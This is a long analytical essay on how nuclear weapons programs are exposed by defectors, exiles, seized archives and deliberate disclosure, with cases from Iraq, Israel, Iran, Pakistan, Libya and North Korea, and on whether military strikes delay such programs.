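His story fitted what inspectors had already seen but not understood. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, recall that the first team had concluded that Tarmiya was not a centrifuge or missile plant. Its largest finished hall measured about 80 by 120 meters, and two buildings beside it held some 130 transformers of one megawatt each. Calutron enrichment is one of the few industrial processes that need so much power in so small a space. An earlier hint had come from Western hostages whom Iraq held near nuclear sites until December 1990. Particles collected from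 them reportedly pointed to calutrons, though not conclusively. Even after inspectors began to understand the calutrons' role, some outside experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had committed so much to them.

The engineer had worked on some of the equipment and knew many of the sites, and he was right about both, but he was much less reliable about quantities. Press reports said he had claimed that Iraq had secretly made 40 kg of highly enriched uranium. American officials who knew his testimony said he had no first-hand knowledge of output, and inspectors estimated that July that Iraq had made at most 3 kg. The calutrons had made 7.3 grams, so the claimed figure was more than 5,000 times the actual amount.

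### Chang, Vanunu and Kamel

Chang Hsien-yi was deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research and had worked for the CIA since the early 1980s. In January 1988 the CIA brought him and his family to the United States. Taiwan belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the institute's 40-megawatt reactor was under inspection. Chang could explain that this visible work was meant to shorten the time Taiwan would need to make a bomb if it decided to. He did not reveal a hidden plant. Washington used his information to press Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, who took office days after Chang left. Taiwan shut the reactor down that year.

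Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor complex for about nine years before he gave his story to The Sunday Times of London, which published it on October 5, 1986. He described an underground plutonium separation plant that American visitors to Dimona in the 1960s had not found, and he had about 60 photographs. The newspaper had physicists question him and study the photographs.

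Vanunu put Dimona's output at about 40 kg of plutonium a year. If a reactor makes one gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, that would take about 110 megawatts running continuously, but Israel had publicly said the reactor's power was about 24. The newspaper's experts concluded that Israel had enlarged the reactor, and estimated that it had made enough material for 100 to 200 weapons. Later estimates of Israel's arsenal are mostly lower. Vanunu's photographs were strong evidence of what the plant did, but could not confirm how much it had made. Israel's response also suggests that he had revealed real secrets. Before the story appeared, an Israeli agent lured him from London to Rome, where others abducted him. An Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

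Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq could not know what he would reveal, so it made its own disclosures first. Within two weeks, Iraqi officials led inspectors to crates holding more than half a million pages at Kamel's chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them. Iraq then admitted its 1990 crash program to build a bomb from safeguarded fuel and the role of the Rashidiya site in its centrifuge work.

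That year Iraq also handed over a 198-page progress report by the weapon designers at Al Atheer. The IAEA considered it particularly important because it covered months missing from the papers inspectors had seized in 1991. The designers had issued it on September 10, 1991, four months after inspections began in Iraq.

Kamel also told UN officials in Amman that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, after receiving assurances of a pardon, and was dead within days. In 2002 American officials cited his defection as proof of how much inspectors could miss, but left out his statement that the weapons had been destroyed. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that he had been largely right.

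### The exiles who named Natanz

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. At the time, the United States listed the group and its armed partner, the Mujahedin-e Khalq, as terrorist organizations.

The group gave the correct locations but described Natanz only vaguely, as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant. IAEA inspectors confirmed this in February 2003, when they saw about 160 finished centrifuges there.

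The source of the group's information is still unclear. It credits its own network inside Iran, but several journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the material. American agencies reportedly knew of Natanz before the press conference and had already discussed it with the IAEA. A government would have had good reason to publish its findings through the exiles, since Iran would then look for a traitor among the group's contacts instead of asking how a foreign service had learned of the plant.

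The group's later record is mixed. In early 2003 it said that Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop, was part of the centrifuge program, and inspectors later found particles of enriched uranium there. In 2010 it said that tunnels near Qazvin were an enrichment plant, but American officials said they had known about the tunnels for years and had no reason to think they were nuclear.

Its most embarrassing claim, made in February 2015 during talks on the nuclear deal, was that Iran had a secret underground enrichment site in Tehran called Lavizan-3. Its evidence included a photograph of a heavy shielded door. Jeffrey Lewis and other analysts traced the photograph to the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. The building apparently belonged to a firm that makes identity documents, and no evidence of enrichment there has emerged since.

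### The files in the Baghdad parking lot

Early on September 23, 1991, a 44-member inspection team led by Kay arrived at short notice at a building in Baghdad and found a large store of nuclear records. According to a United Nations (1991) press release, the inspectors initially judged that the papers indicated a nuclear weapons program. An Iraqi liaison officer, acting on instructions, told the team it could not take the papers away.

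Iraqi officials seized back some of the documents. The next day the inspectors found a second set and refused to give it up, so Iraq would not let them leave. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records a four-day standoff in the parking lot. The team slept in cars and buses, and Kay gave television interviews by mobile phone. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* reported that the inspectors still had their files, film and videotapes when the soldiers withdrew.

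Until then the inspectors had found equipment for enriching uranium, which Iraq insisted was for civilian use. The files showed that it was for a weapons program, which the IAEA judged "advanced and sophisticated." About three weeks later, Iraq stopped denying that it had worked on a bomb.

There were good reasons to trust the papers. Iraqi officials had written them only for each other, and they matched equipment that inspectors had already photographed. Iraq would also have had little reason to try to get them back if they were fakes.

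In a letter to the United Nations dated September 24, 1991, Iraq complained in particular that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. Inspectors can use a staff list to learn how a program is organized and whom to interview, but a foreign intelligence service could use the same list to recruit people or kill them.

### The archive from Tehran

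In early 2018 Israeli agents broke into a plain warehouse outside central Tehran and took some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs, about a fifth of an archive on Iran's nuclear weapons work. Israeli officials said Iran had collected and indexed the material in 2015 and 2016, as it concluded the nuclear deal, and stored it in shipping containers on trailers so that it could move everything at once. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the theft on April 30, 2018, eight days before President Trump withdrew from the deal.

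*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) is an account of the material by six outside specialists from Harvard's Belfer Center. Intelligence officials briefed them in Israel in January 2019, and they saw selected documents, including a few originals. None of them read Persian or was an expert in authentication, and they could not tell whether the archive also held papers that would put parts of the program in a better light. They still found the case for authenticity convincing, because the documents were so detailed and fitted so well with public information. Iran denied that the archive was real and said it was absurd to think it would leave such papers in a "random warehouse".

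Israel also gave full copies to the United States, Britain, France and the IAEA, which could check them against their own records. The strongest support for the archive's authenticity comes from samples that inspectors took in 2019 and 2020 at three undeclared sites identified by Israel or in the archive. All three had man-made uranium particles, which forged documents could not have put there. The particles do not prove that every document is genuine, but they were among the findings that led to the IAEA board's resolution of June 2025.

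| Question | Public knowledge before 2018 | What the archive added |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Possibly only an option to build a bomb later | An approved plan for five weapons of 10 kilotons each and an underground test |
| Progress by 2003 | Feasibility studies and some relevant skills | A finished weapon design and preparations for manufacture |
| Foreign experts | The Khan network and one former Soviet specialist | More than a dozen people from several countries |
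| Work after 2003 | Some activity, but no coordinated effort | A coordinated effort, split into open and secret parts |

The archive also revealed an unfinished plant, a tunnel complex that Iran had dug at its Parchin military base for casting and machining uranium metal for bombs. Israel and the United States knew about a tunnel there but had not connected it with nuclear work. When Iran halted most of the program in late 2003, it had bought the equipment but not installed it, so there was nothing inside for a sensor to detect. Its engineers had also practiced with tungsten instead of uranium, apparently to avoid leaving traces. Other papers showed that Iran was choosing places for a nuclear test and had set aside money to buy highly enriched uranium abroad, but not how it expected to find a seller.

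Arnold and colleagues were troubled that so much had stayed hidden from agencies that believed they had deeply penetrated Iran's program. They also noted that intelligence services and inspectors had found nearly all of Iran's work on producing fissile material. The agencies had mainly missed the less visible work on the weapon itself, so an attacker would still have known about most of the plants worth bombing.

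The documents largely end in the mid-2000s, so they cannot establish Iran's intentions since then. Israeli officials also said that about 70% of the old staff had moved to a newer defense research organization, but that claim did not come from the archive.

### Curveball and the tests of a source

Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq had put biological weapons laboratories on trucks. The Germans passed about 100 reports from al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, to the United States, but would not let American officers question him. Secretary of State Colin Powell used his account before the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. The laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had made the story up.

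Other exiles had made false nuclear claims. In 2001 the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, introduced Adnan al-Haideri to American officials and reporters. He described secret weapons sites under villas and a hospital, but when American officials took him back to Iraq in 2004, he reportedly could not identify any of them. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official who had left Iraq in 1994, told a Senate committee in 2002 that Iraq could have enough enriched uranium for three bombs by 2005. Kamel had called him a professional liar in Amman in 1995.

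These cases and the successful ones suggest four tests of a source's claims: whether the source had direct access, what motive the source or its sponsor had, whether physical evidence supported them, and whether other sources were independent.

| Source | Direct access | Motive to mislead | Physical evidence | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi engineer, 1991 | To equipment, not output figures | Asylum | Magnets and transformers | Particles from hostages |
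| Vanunu, 1986 | Worked in the plant | Opposed Israel's nuclear weapons | His own photographs | Little |
| Iranian exiles, 2002 | Unclear | Overthrow of the government | Images, then inspection | Possibly the same original source |
| Iranian exiles, 2015 | Unclear | The same | A picture from a safe company | None |
| Curveball | Had lost the relevant job in 1995 | Asylum | Satellite images contradicted him | Weak |
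| Tehran archive | The program's own papers | Israel opposed the nuclear deal | Uranium particles | Earlier IAEA findings |

A defector's motive is the weakest guide to whether he is telling the truth. Curveball and the engineer who defected in 1991 both wanted asylum, but only Curveball lied. Governments would have few informants if they accepted only people who wanted nothing in return. A strong motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but not to reject it.

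Whether a source's claim deserves belief depends on what he had access to. A technician can describe the machine in front of him but may have only heard how much the plant produces. The engineer's accurate account of the calutrons and his mistaken claim about 40 kg therefore had to be judged separately.

Physical evidence is the best test of a source's claims, provided that analysts let it count against the source. Curveball had described trucks driving in and out of a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall across their path. Some analysts supposed that the wall was there to deceive satellites. The idea had some basis, since Iraq had designed its Tarmiya site to mislead photo interpreters. But if analysts treat contrary evidence as proof of concealment, no evidence can show them that a source is lying.

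The independence of sources matters more than their number. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and an informant would report it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. One report raises the chance to 40%. A second, independent report raises it to 80%, but if the second informant only repeats the first, the chance stays at 40%. Powell cited four sources for the mobile laboratories. Under these assumptions, four independent sources would have made the claim more than 99% certain, but nearly all the information came from Curveball. Another of the four, a former major, had come through the Iraqi National Congress. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already marked him as a fabricator, but its warning did not reach the people preparing Powell's speech.

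### What it costs to keep people quiet

A state can limit what an informant can reveal by telling workers only what they need to know for their jobs. The engineer who defected in 1991 could name many sites but did not know how much uranium they had made. Like keeping duplicate plants apart, this secrecy prevents engineers from learning from one another's mistakes.

Records are harder to keep out of a rival's hands. Iran could have prevented the 2018 theft of its nuclear archive by burning the files, but Arnold and colleagues think it kept them at least partly to preserve the option of resuming weapons work. A state needs its files more when its program is paused than when it is running, because its engineers move to other work and forget what they knew.

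States also watch their scientists. After news of the engineer's defection leaked in June 1991, an American official told the Los Angeles Times that Iraq might now put its other nuclear scientists under close surveillance, which would make it harder for American intelligence to reach them.

States punish suspected defectors and informants to frighten those who remain. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared in Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. He went home in 2010, saying the Americans had abducted him, and Iran hanged him in 2016. In August 2025 Iran executed Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear researcher whom its judiciary accused of giving Israel information about a scientist killed in the June war.

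Coercion can also deprive a program of its best people or give them a reason to leave. Around the end of 1979 Iraq jailed Hussain al-Shahristani, one of its leading nuclear scientists, who later said he had refused to work on a bomb. He stayed in prison until he escaped in 1991. Iraq also detained Jaffar, who had protested the arrest, for well over a year before he took charge of the enrichment program. The engineer who exposed the calutrons was working on them only because Iraq had forced him to.

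Scientists may also fear the foreign government that wants their help. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, Israel killed far more Iranian scientists in June 2025 than the six killed in earlier attacks. Israel also threatened many others through social media and offered informants rewards and safety. Some scientists may well accept the offer to save their lives. Others may decide they are safer with their own government's guards, who then also control whom the scientists meet.

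### Why governments withhold what they know

A government that learns of a secret plant may want to expose it, but doing so can reveal how the government found out. If only six people knew a detail, publishing it narrows the other side's search for the informant. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this fear often deters states from revealing violations. In their view, an international organization with the right safeguards can ease the problem by analyzing the intelligence and acting on it while keeping it secret. For example, the IAEA can ask to visit a building without saying who identified it, then publish what its own inspectors find.

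The IAEA began receiving intelligence from governments only after the Gulf War. Davis and Kay wrote that before 1991, governments would not have offered it intelligence, and its directors would probably have refused it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that sharing intelligence is critical to verification even though it creates risks for both the agency and the governments that share it. An agency that relies on one country's tips can look like that country's tool, and it can leak what it is told. Israeli officials told the Belfer group that the Tehran archive contained evidence that Iran had penetrated the IAEA and sometimes knew in advance what inspectors would ask or where they wanted to go. If so, tips that governments gave the agency about Iran may also have reached Iran.

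Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, give another reason for governments to keep quiet about violations. Publicizing violations can weaken the rules by showing how many states break them and making the violator look more threatening to its neighbors. Governments that understand this danger therefore publicize violations selectively. The United States' handling of Taiwan in 1988 fits the argument. It used quiet pressure to close the nuclear program, and a public accusation might have given China a reason to act and other states in the region a reason to want nuclear weapons.

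A state that relies on the threat of attack has another reason to disclose what it knows. Its knowledge cannot deter a rival that is unaware of it, and if the state attacks while keeping its evidence secret, it will struggle to convince others that the strike was justified.

### The $20 million offer

On November 6, 2026, the US State Department's Rewards for Justice program offered up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear program. The offer covered facilities, equipment and personnel, "such as those in the scientific community", and the movement of any of these. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, reposted it. The department did not specify what information would earn the full sum, according to ETV Bharat's *US Offers Rs 188 Crore Reward And 'Possible Relocation'* (2026). In its announcement, the department said the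 IAEA had lost track of centrifuges and other key equipment. Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program* noted that the offer fit poorly with President Trump's repeated claim to have obliterated the program.

The $20 million reward makes sense as a response to the loss of inspections. A technician who helped move uranium out of Isfahan, or a driver who delivered crates to Pickaxe Mountain, could answer questions that satellite images have left open for more than a year. But the money will also attract people selling false information, and their claims are harder to check without inspectors. If a tip concerns a tunnel that nobody can enter, bombing the tunnel may be the only way to verify the tip.

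On November 10, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, protested the offer in letters to the UN secretary-general, the president of the Security Council and Grossi. He wrote that it "risks encouraging espionage activities and the targeting of nuclear scientists and technical personnel", according to Mint's *Iran Asks UN to Condemn $20 Million US Bounty for Nuclear Info*. He also asked Grossi to prevent misuse of safeguards information and to take the matter to the IAEA's board, according to *Araghchi urges UN, IAEA to condemn U.S. nuclear bounty* from the Iranian agency Mehr News. The Business Times reported that Iran also suggested the money could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington.

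Araghchi's fear for the scientists is well founded. The reward covers information on people's movements as well as their work, and Israel, America's partner in both wars, has killed Iranian scientists at home. The worry about inspectors is also reasonable, since they have seen the inside of plants that few other foreigners have entered. But Iran had already kept inspectors out of the bombed plants for 16 months before anyone offered the reward, so the reward cannot be why it did so. Keeping inspectors out has also made informants far more valuable to Washington.

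## Why threatened states reveal what they had hidden

Informants expose some nuclear programs, but states also reveal them on purpose. A weapon that rivals don't know about can't deter them, so a state that builds one in secret eventually has to reveal it to benefit from it. But revealing the program before it can survive an attack mostly helps rivals target it.

Suppose a rival values destroying a program at 100 points and expects to lose 40 points in aircraft, retaliation and diplomatic damage if it attacks. It gains from attacking if the raid has a better than 40% chance of success. A state should therefore hide a soft plant that bombs would destroy 95% of the time, but it can safely reveal a buried plant that they would destroy 30% of the time. If the threat of retaliation raised the rival's expected losses above 95 points, even the soft plant would no longer be worth attacking.

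States reveal nuclear work to deter an attack, to bargain from a stronger position, to preempt exposure by others, or to trade the program away.

### Which secrets a state can afford to reveal

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which can lose all their military value once a rival understands them. Unlike a tank, which still works after the enemy has seen it, a method of hacking missiles fails once the enemy fixes the flaw. They explain that the owner of such a capability has three unattractive options. It can stay silent and deter nobody, claim to have a capability that the rival may not believe exists, or demonstrate the capability and help the rival counter it.

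Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that a state can benefit from revealing a secret capability during a long peacetime competition. Most scholars had assumed that states would nearly always stay silent. In Green and Long's account, whether revealing helps depends on the capability's uniqueness, meaning whether the state has other ways to do the same job, and on how well the rival is likely to respond.

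| | Rival can respond quickly and cheaply | Rival would respond slowly or at great cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner has no substitute** | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| **Owner has substitutes** | Depends on the case | Reveal |

The main example is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States had no comparable source of warning and thought the Soviets could easily fix the weakness, so it kept the tracking secret. A spy ring in the US Navy exposed it anyway. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s American officials had regained some of the capability and were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines, so they spoke openly about the tracking. Long gives this account in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast.

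Long also thinks that a state usually gains little by revealing a secret in a crisis. Its rival can back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later, unless the state has secured a lasting political gain in the meantime.

The same reasoning applies to nuclear plants if an air raid counts as the rival's response. Syria had only one reactor, and Israel needed only minutes to destroy it, so Syria had a strong reason to hide it. A state with several plants, or with finished weapons that a rival can't find, has much less to lose by revealing them. Long's objection about crises also doesn't apply to finished weapons, because the rival can't fix them the way it would fix a software flaw.

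### A. Q. Khan's warning to India

In the winter of 1986–87, India held Brasstacks, a large military exercise near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared an invasion and mobilized its army. On January 28, A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, told the visiting Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar that Pakistan had the bomb and would use it if India drove the country "to the wall."

Chari (2013), in *Nuclear Signaling in South Asia*, shows why the threat had little effect on the crisis. Tension had peaked on January 23, when the two governments agreed to talk. Nayar then spent weeks offering his story to newspapers, and The Observer in London published it on March 1, a day before the two sides agreed to withdraw their troops. An earlier study that Chari co-wrote concluded that the message had not reached India in time to matter. Chari later learned from an Indian embassy official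 that Nayar had gone to the ambassador in Islamabad soon after the interview. India therefore probably heard the threat within days but ignored it. General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, who led the Indian army, believed that Pakistan was far from having a weapon it could deliver.

India also had reason to wonder whether Khan spoke for his government. Nayar said he had provoked Khan by making up a remark from an Indian official that Pakistan had neither the people nor the materials for a bomb. In Deccan Herald's *The Father of Pakistan’s Atomic Bomb*, Nayar recalled his impression that Khan had been told to drop a hint and had gone too far. Many people in Islamabad thought only the army could have approved the meeting, and a 2013 press account named General Aslam Beg, then the army's second-in-command, as its planner. But after publication, officials had Khan call the interview "false and concocted",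 and President Mohammad Zia ul-Haq reportedly reprimanded him and took the weapons work away from his laboratory. A threat is weak if the government denies it, even if someone in that government arranged it.

Zia then gave a more careful version himself. In Time's *Pakistan Knocking at the Nuclear Door*, he said that Pakistan could build a bomb but denied any intention of doing so. This wording let him warn India that an attack might lead to a nuclear response, while the United States could continue its aid, which by law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

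### What North Korea showed Hecker

North Korea denied having any enrichment program on each of Siegfried Hecker's first six visits. In September 2009 it told the UN Security Council that its enrichment experiments had succeeded, and on November 12, 2010, it showed Hecker an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. He was a useful witness because he had directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and could recognize what he saw.

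In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes looking down from an observation deck into two halls, each about 50 meters long and filled with closely spaced centrifuges. He had expected a few small cascades but saw more than a thousand machines, with a control room that would have fit in at a modern American plant. The chief process engineer told the visitors there were 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. He also said he had not wanted to show them the plant but his superiors had ordered him to. The hosts hurried the visitors through and answered questions only when pressed.

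Hecker could confirm that the machines were there, but not whether they were running, whether North Korea had made all the parts itself, as the engineer claimed, or whether the product was really low-enriched uranium for a power reactor. The stated capacity implied 4 SWU per machine, about four times Hecker's figure for Iran's working centrifuges. At that rate the plant could make about 2 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium a year, or up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium if North Korea rearranged the cascades. When Hecker said that other countries would worry about this, an official replied that they could think what they wanted.

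The visit also made Hecker more worried about plants he had not seen. His greatest concern was that an equal or larger plant, set up to produce weapons material, existed somewhere else. The centrifuges he saw stood in a former fuel-rod workshop that he had visited in February 2008. Foreign analysts watched the complex closely, but nobody had noticed the conversion. North Korea said it had started construction in April 2009, while Iran had needed about 20 years to reach a similar number of working machines. If the date was true, North Korea had worked so quickly that it had probably practiced elsewhere. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Program*, agreed that North Korea appeared to have done better than Iran in less time, if its statements were accurate.

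North Korea could risk showing the plant because it had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. Hecker wrote that a military attack was "out of the question" and saw engagement as the only hope. By showing the plant, North Korea signaled to Washington that it was too late to prevent enrichment and that any agreement would have to cover a second route to the bomb. It was also asking for talks. The hosts said they were willing to resume the stalled six-party negotiations but would not wait for them, and a senior official suggested starting from a joint US–North Korean statement from 2000. But the plant may also have served the small power reactor under construction nearby, and Hecker took North Korea's wish for nuclear electricity seriously.

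### From a guided visit to published photographs

In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, in another enrichment plant, probably the one at Kangson, and in June 2026 it published photographs of him in a third. WKNO's *North Korea unveils a new plant to produce fuel for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that experts think Kim wants recognition as a nuclear power, so that he can demand an end to UN sanctions and later trade away part of his arsenal. The pictures fit that aim. The South Korean researcher Hong Min told CNN that the control room and piping presented a "completed factory in operation" (Lendon, Bae and Ripley, *Kim Jong Un inspects new nuclear plant, plans ‘exponential’ weapons production ramp-up*, 2026).

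State media did not give the location in June, but within days the IAEA reported that the interior in the photographs matched a new building at Yongbyon. Beyond Parallel, a project of the think tank CSIS, dates the start of construction to December 2024. The agency had pointed out the building's resemblance to the Kangson plant a year before the photographs appeared, so the photographs revealed little about where to strike, but they did help analysts estimate the building's output. Van Diepen (2026), in *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles*, cites one expert's count of about 4,600 centrifuges and another's estimate that they could make 100–200 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least four to eight weapons.

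VERTIC, a British research group, estimated North Korea's total enrichment capacity at 90,900 SWU a year in 2026, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is more than 11 times the figure Hecker heard on his 2010 visit, and enough for about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. The number of plants is less certain. A South Korean minister said in 2025 that there were four, while the IAEA counted at least two active ones in March 2026. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists Kusong as a suspected enrichment site, along with Yongbyon and Kangson. North Korea has never shown a plant at Kusong, so it may still be hiding some of its capacity.

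North Korea makes less effort to hide its work at Yongbyon. In mid-September 2026 it began another extension to the plant Hecker had visited. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*, identified the work in commercial satellite images on September 29, seven weeks before Grossi told the IAEA's board that the exterior was complete. A state that feared an air raid would be unlikely to build this openly, but North Korea has less reason to fear one now that an attacker would have to expect nuclear retaliation.

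### Disclosing first, and trading the program away

A state that expects exposure can gain by announcing its secret first. It can choose the words, claim that it followed the rules and make its accusers look late. Iran probably did this with its letter about Fordow in September 2009, and Iraq did it after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995. Such disclosures are poor evidence of openness, because the state is giving up a secret it expects to lose anyway. When Iran announced the Isfahan plant in June 2025, by contrast, it presented the announcement as retaliation.

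Libya revealed its program in order to give it up. In March 2003, as the United States and Britain prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan envoys told British intelligence that their government was willing to discuss its banned weapons. That October, the United States and Britain had the freighter BBC China diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts that Khan's network was sending to Libya. Libya then let American and British experts visit its sites, and on December 19 it publicly renounced the program. Libya had offered to talk before the seizure, so the seizure can't have prompted that offer, but it probably made Libya reveal more, and sooner.

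Libya had relatively little to lose. It had bomb drawings from Khan's network and had ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges, but it had assembled only small test cascades, and inspectors found no sign that it had enriched uranium. Libya was so far from a weapon that its program was worth more as something to trade. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

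The disclosure also exposed Libya's suppliers. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Hecker notes that the material recovered in Libya reportedly included uranium gas from North Korea, which at the time denied making any. In 2011, rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry had already called the 2003 deal a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. The deal did not cause the uprising, but other governments could see that giving up his program had not protected him.

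### Israel's policy of ambiguity

Israel has only partly revealed its arsenal. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and since the 1960s its leaders have repeated that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" them to the Middle East, without ever defining "introduce". Historians believe that in September 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding under which the United States stopped pressing Israel about its program, and Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce one.

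Under Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons, its enemies have to plan for a nuclear response, but Arab governments face less public pressure to build weapons of their own, and the United States does not have to punish an ally openly. The policy works because foreign intelligence leaks and Mordechai Vanunu's photographs convinced most observers that the weapons exist, so Israel gets much of the deterrence without claiming to have them. The disadvantage is that nobody knows exactly what would lead Israel to use them. The suspected arsenal did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli-held territory in 1973, though both fought for limited aims.

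Ambiguity is far more dangerous for a state that has no weapon. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator that he had kept UN inspectors out partly because he feared that Iran would learn how weak Iraq was. Iran may have believed Iraq was stronger than it was, but the United States invaded.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a state can both reveal and conceal a weapon by showing what it does and hiding how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States did something similar in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. North Korea did this more simply in June 2026, when it published a photograph of Kim beside a cone-shaped design, possibly a warhead, but blurred the drawing.

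### Proof without an address

Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as the product of capability, will and the rival's belief in both. If belief is zero, so is the product, however good the weapon is. A claim alone does little to create belief, because a state without a bomb can make the same claim. Suppose India thought there was a 5% chance that Pakistan had a weapon, and that Pakistan would boast of one 80% of the time if it did and 40% of the time if it didn't. Khan's boast would then raise the estimate only to about 10%.

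Evidence of a capability is persuasive when it would be very hard to produce without that capability. An explosive test is the clearest example. Khan told Nayar that Pakistan had tested its bomb with a laboratory simulation, which outsiders could not check. In May 1998 Pakistan answered India's nuclear tests with its own, and foreign seismic stations recorded them. Khan said afterward that India had tried to call Pakistan's bluff, according to The News (1998). A test also reveals only the test site, not where the state makes or stores its weapons. But it uses up scarce material, and a state that tests its only bomb proves it can build one but has none left.

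A state can also show a sample of its nuclear material. In January 2004 North Korea showed Hecker a piece of plutonium metal, which was evidence that it had reprocessed its reactor fuel. A sample need not reveal where the rest of the material is kept, but it also can't show how much the state has.

Photographs and visits are riskier because the details that make them convincing also help rivals find the building. Analysts recognized al-Kibar from its windows and a ventilation duct, and the IAEA matched Kim's centrifuge halls to a building at Yongbyon by comparing the photographs with satellite images, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026). A more cautious state could photograph a few machines against a blank wall, but rivals might then suspect that the casings were empty. Even Hecker, who saw 2,000 centrifuges in person, had to rely on his hosts' claim that they were running.

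## Whether the threat of attack stops programs or drives them underground

Iraq organized a larger program in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Syria is not known to have built another reactor since Israel bombed one there in 2007. Libya gave up its program although no one had bombed its nuclear plants. Cases like these can support almost any view of how threats affect nuclear programs, so some political scientists have counted attacks across many countries, and others have modeled the choices that a threatened state and its rival face.

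### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 of a state attacking, or seriously considering attacking, another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged.

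Fox and colleagues reran the study's data and code in 2020 and reproduced its result for violent conflict, an estimated effect of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the link is fairly well supported, but its strength is uncertain. Rerunning the same data and code can reveal calculation errors but not errors in choosing the cases.

Individual cases fit the pattern. Fuhrmann notes that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although several democracies also pursued or considered a bomb. Algeria may have wanted a bomb, but Israel did not attack its nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

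The study also found that fear of retaliation or condemnation did not deter attackers, which is harder to reconcile with the historical cases. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, and fear of international condemnation was one reason it never attacked the plant. The United States decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994, partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. President Bush wrote in his memoir that he turned down Israel's request to bomb al-Kibar because attacking without warning or justification "would create severe blowback". The study may have reached a different result because it combined attacks with plans for attacks, and fear of the consequences can stop a government from carrying out an attack even if it doesn't stop the government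 from planning one.

### Whether attacks delay a program

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) summarized that work and a second study of the effects of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. By the paper's count, only Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria took place in peacetime. Those two raids seem to have caused a modest delay, though the dispute over Osirak shows how uncertain such estimates are. Wartime attacks delayed programs less. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norsk Hydro heavy-water plant and set production back by only a few months.

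Israel's raids benefited from conditions that attackers cannot count on. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work in one place, and Israel knew where it was. The 1981 raid also led France, a supplier, to refuse Iraq's program further help. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps expected an attack on Iran to work less well, because Iran had spread out its plants, might be hiding others, and had the skilled people to rebuild quickly without foreign help.

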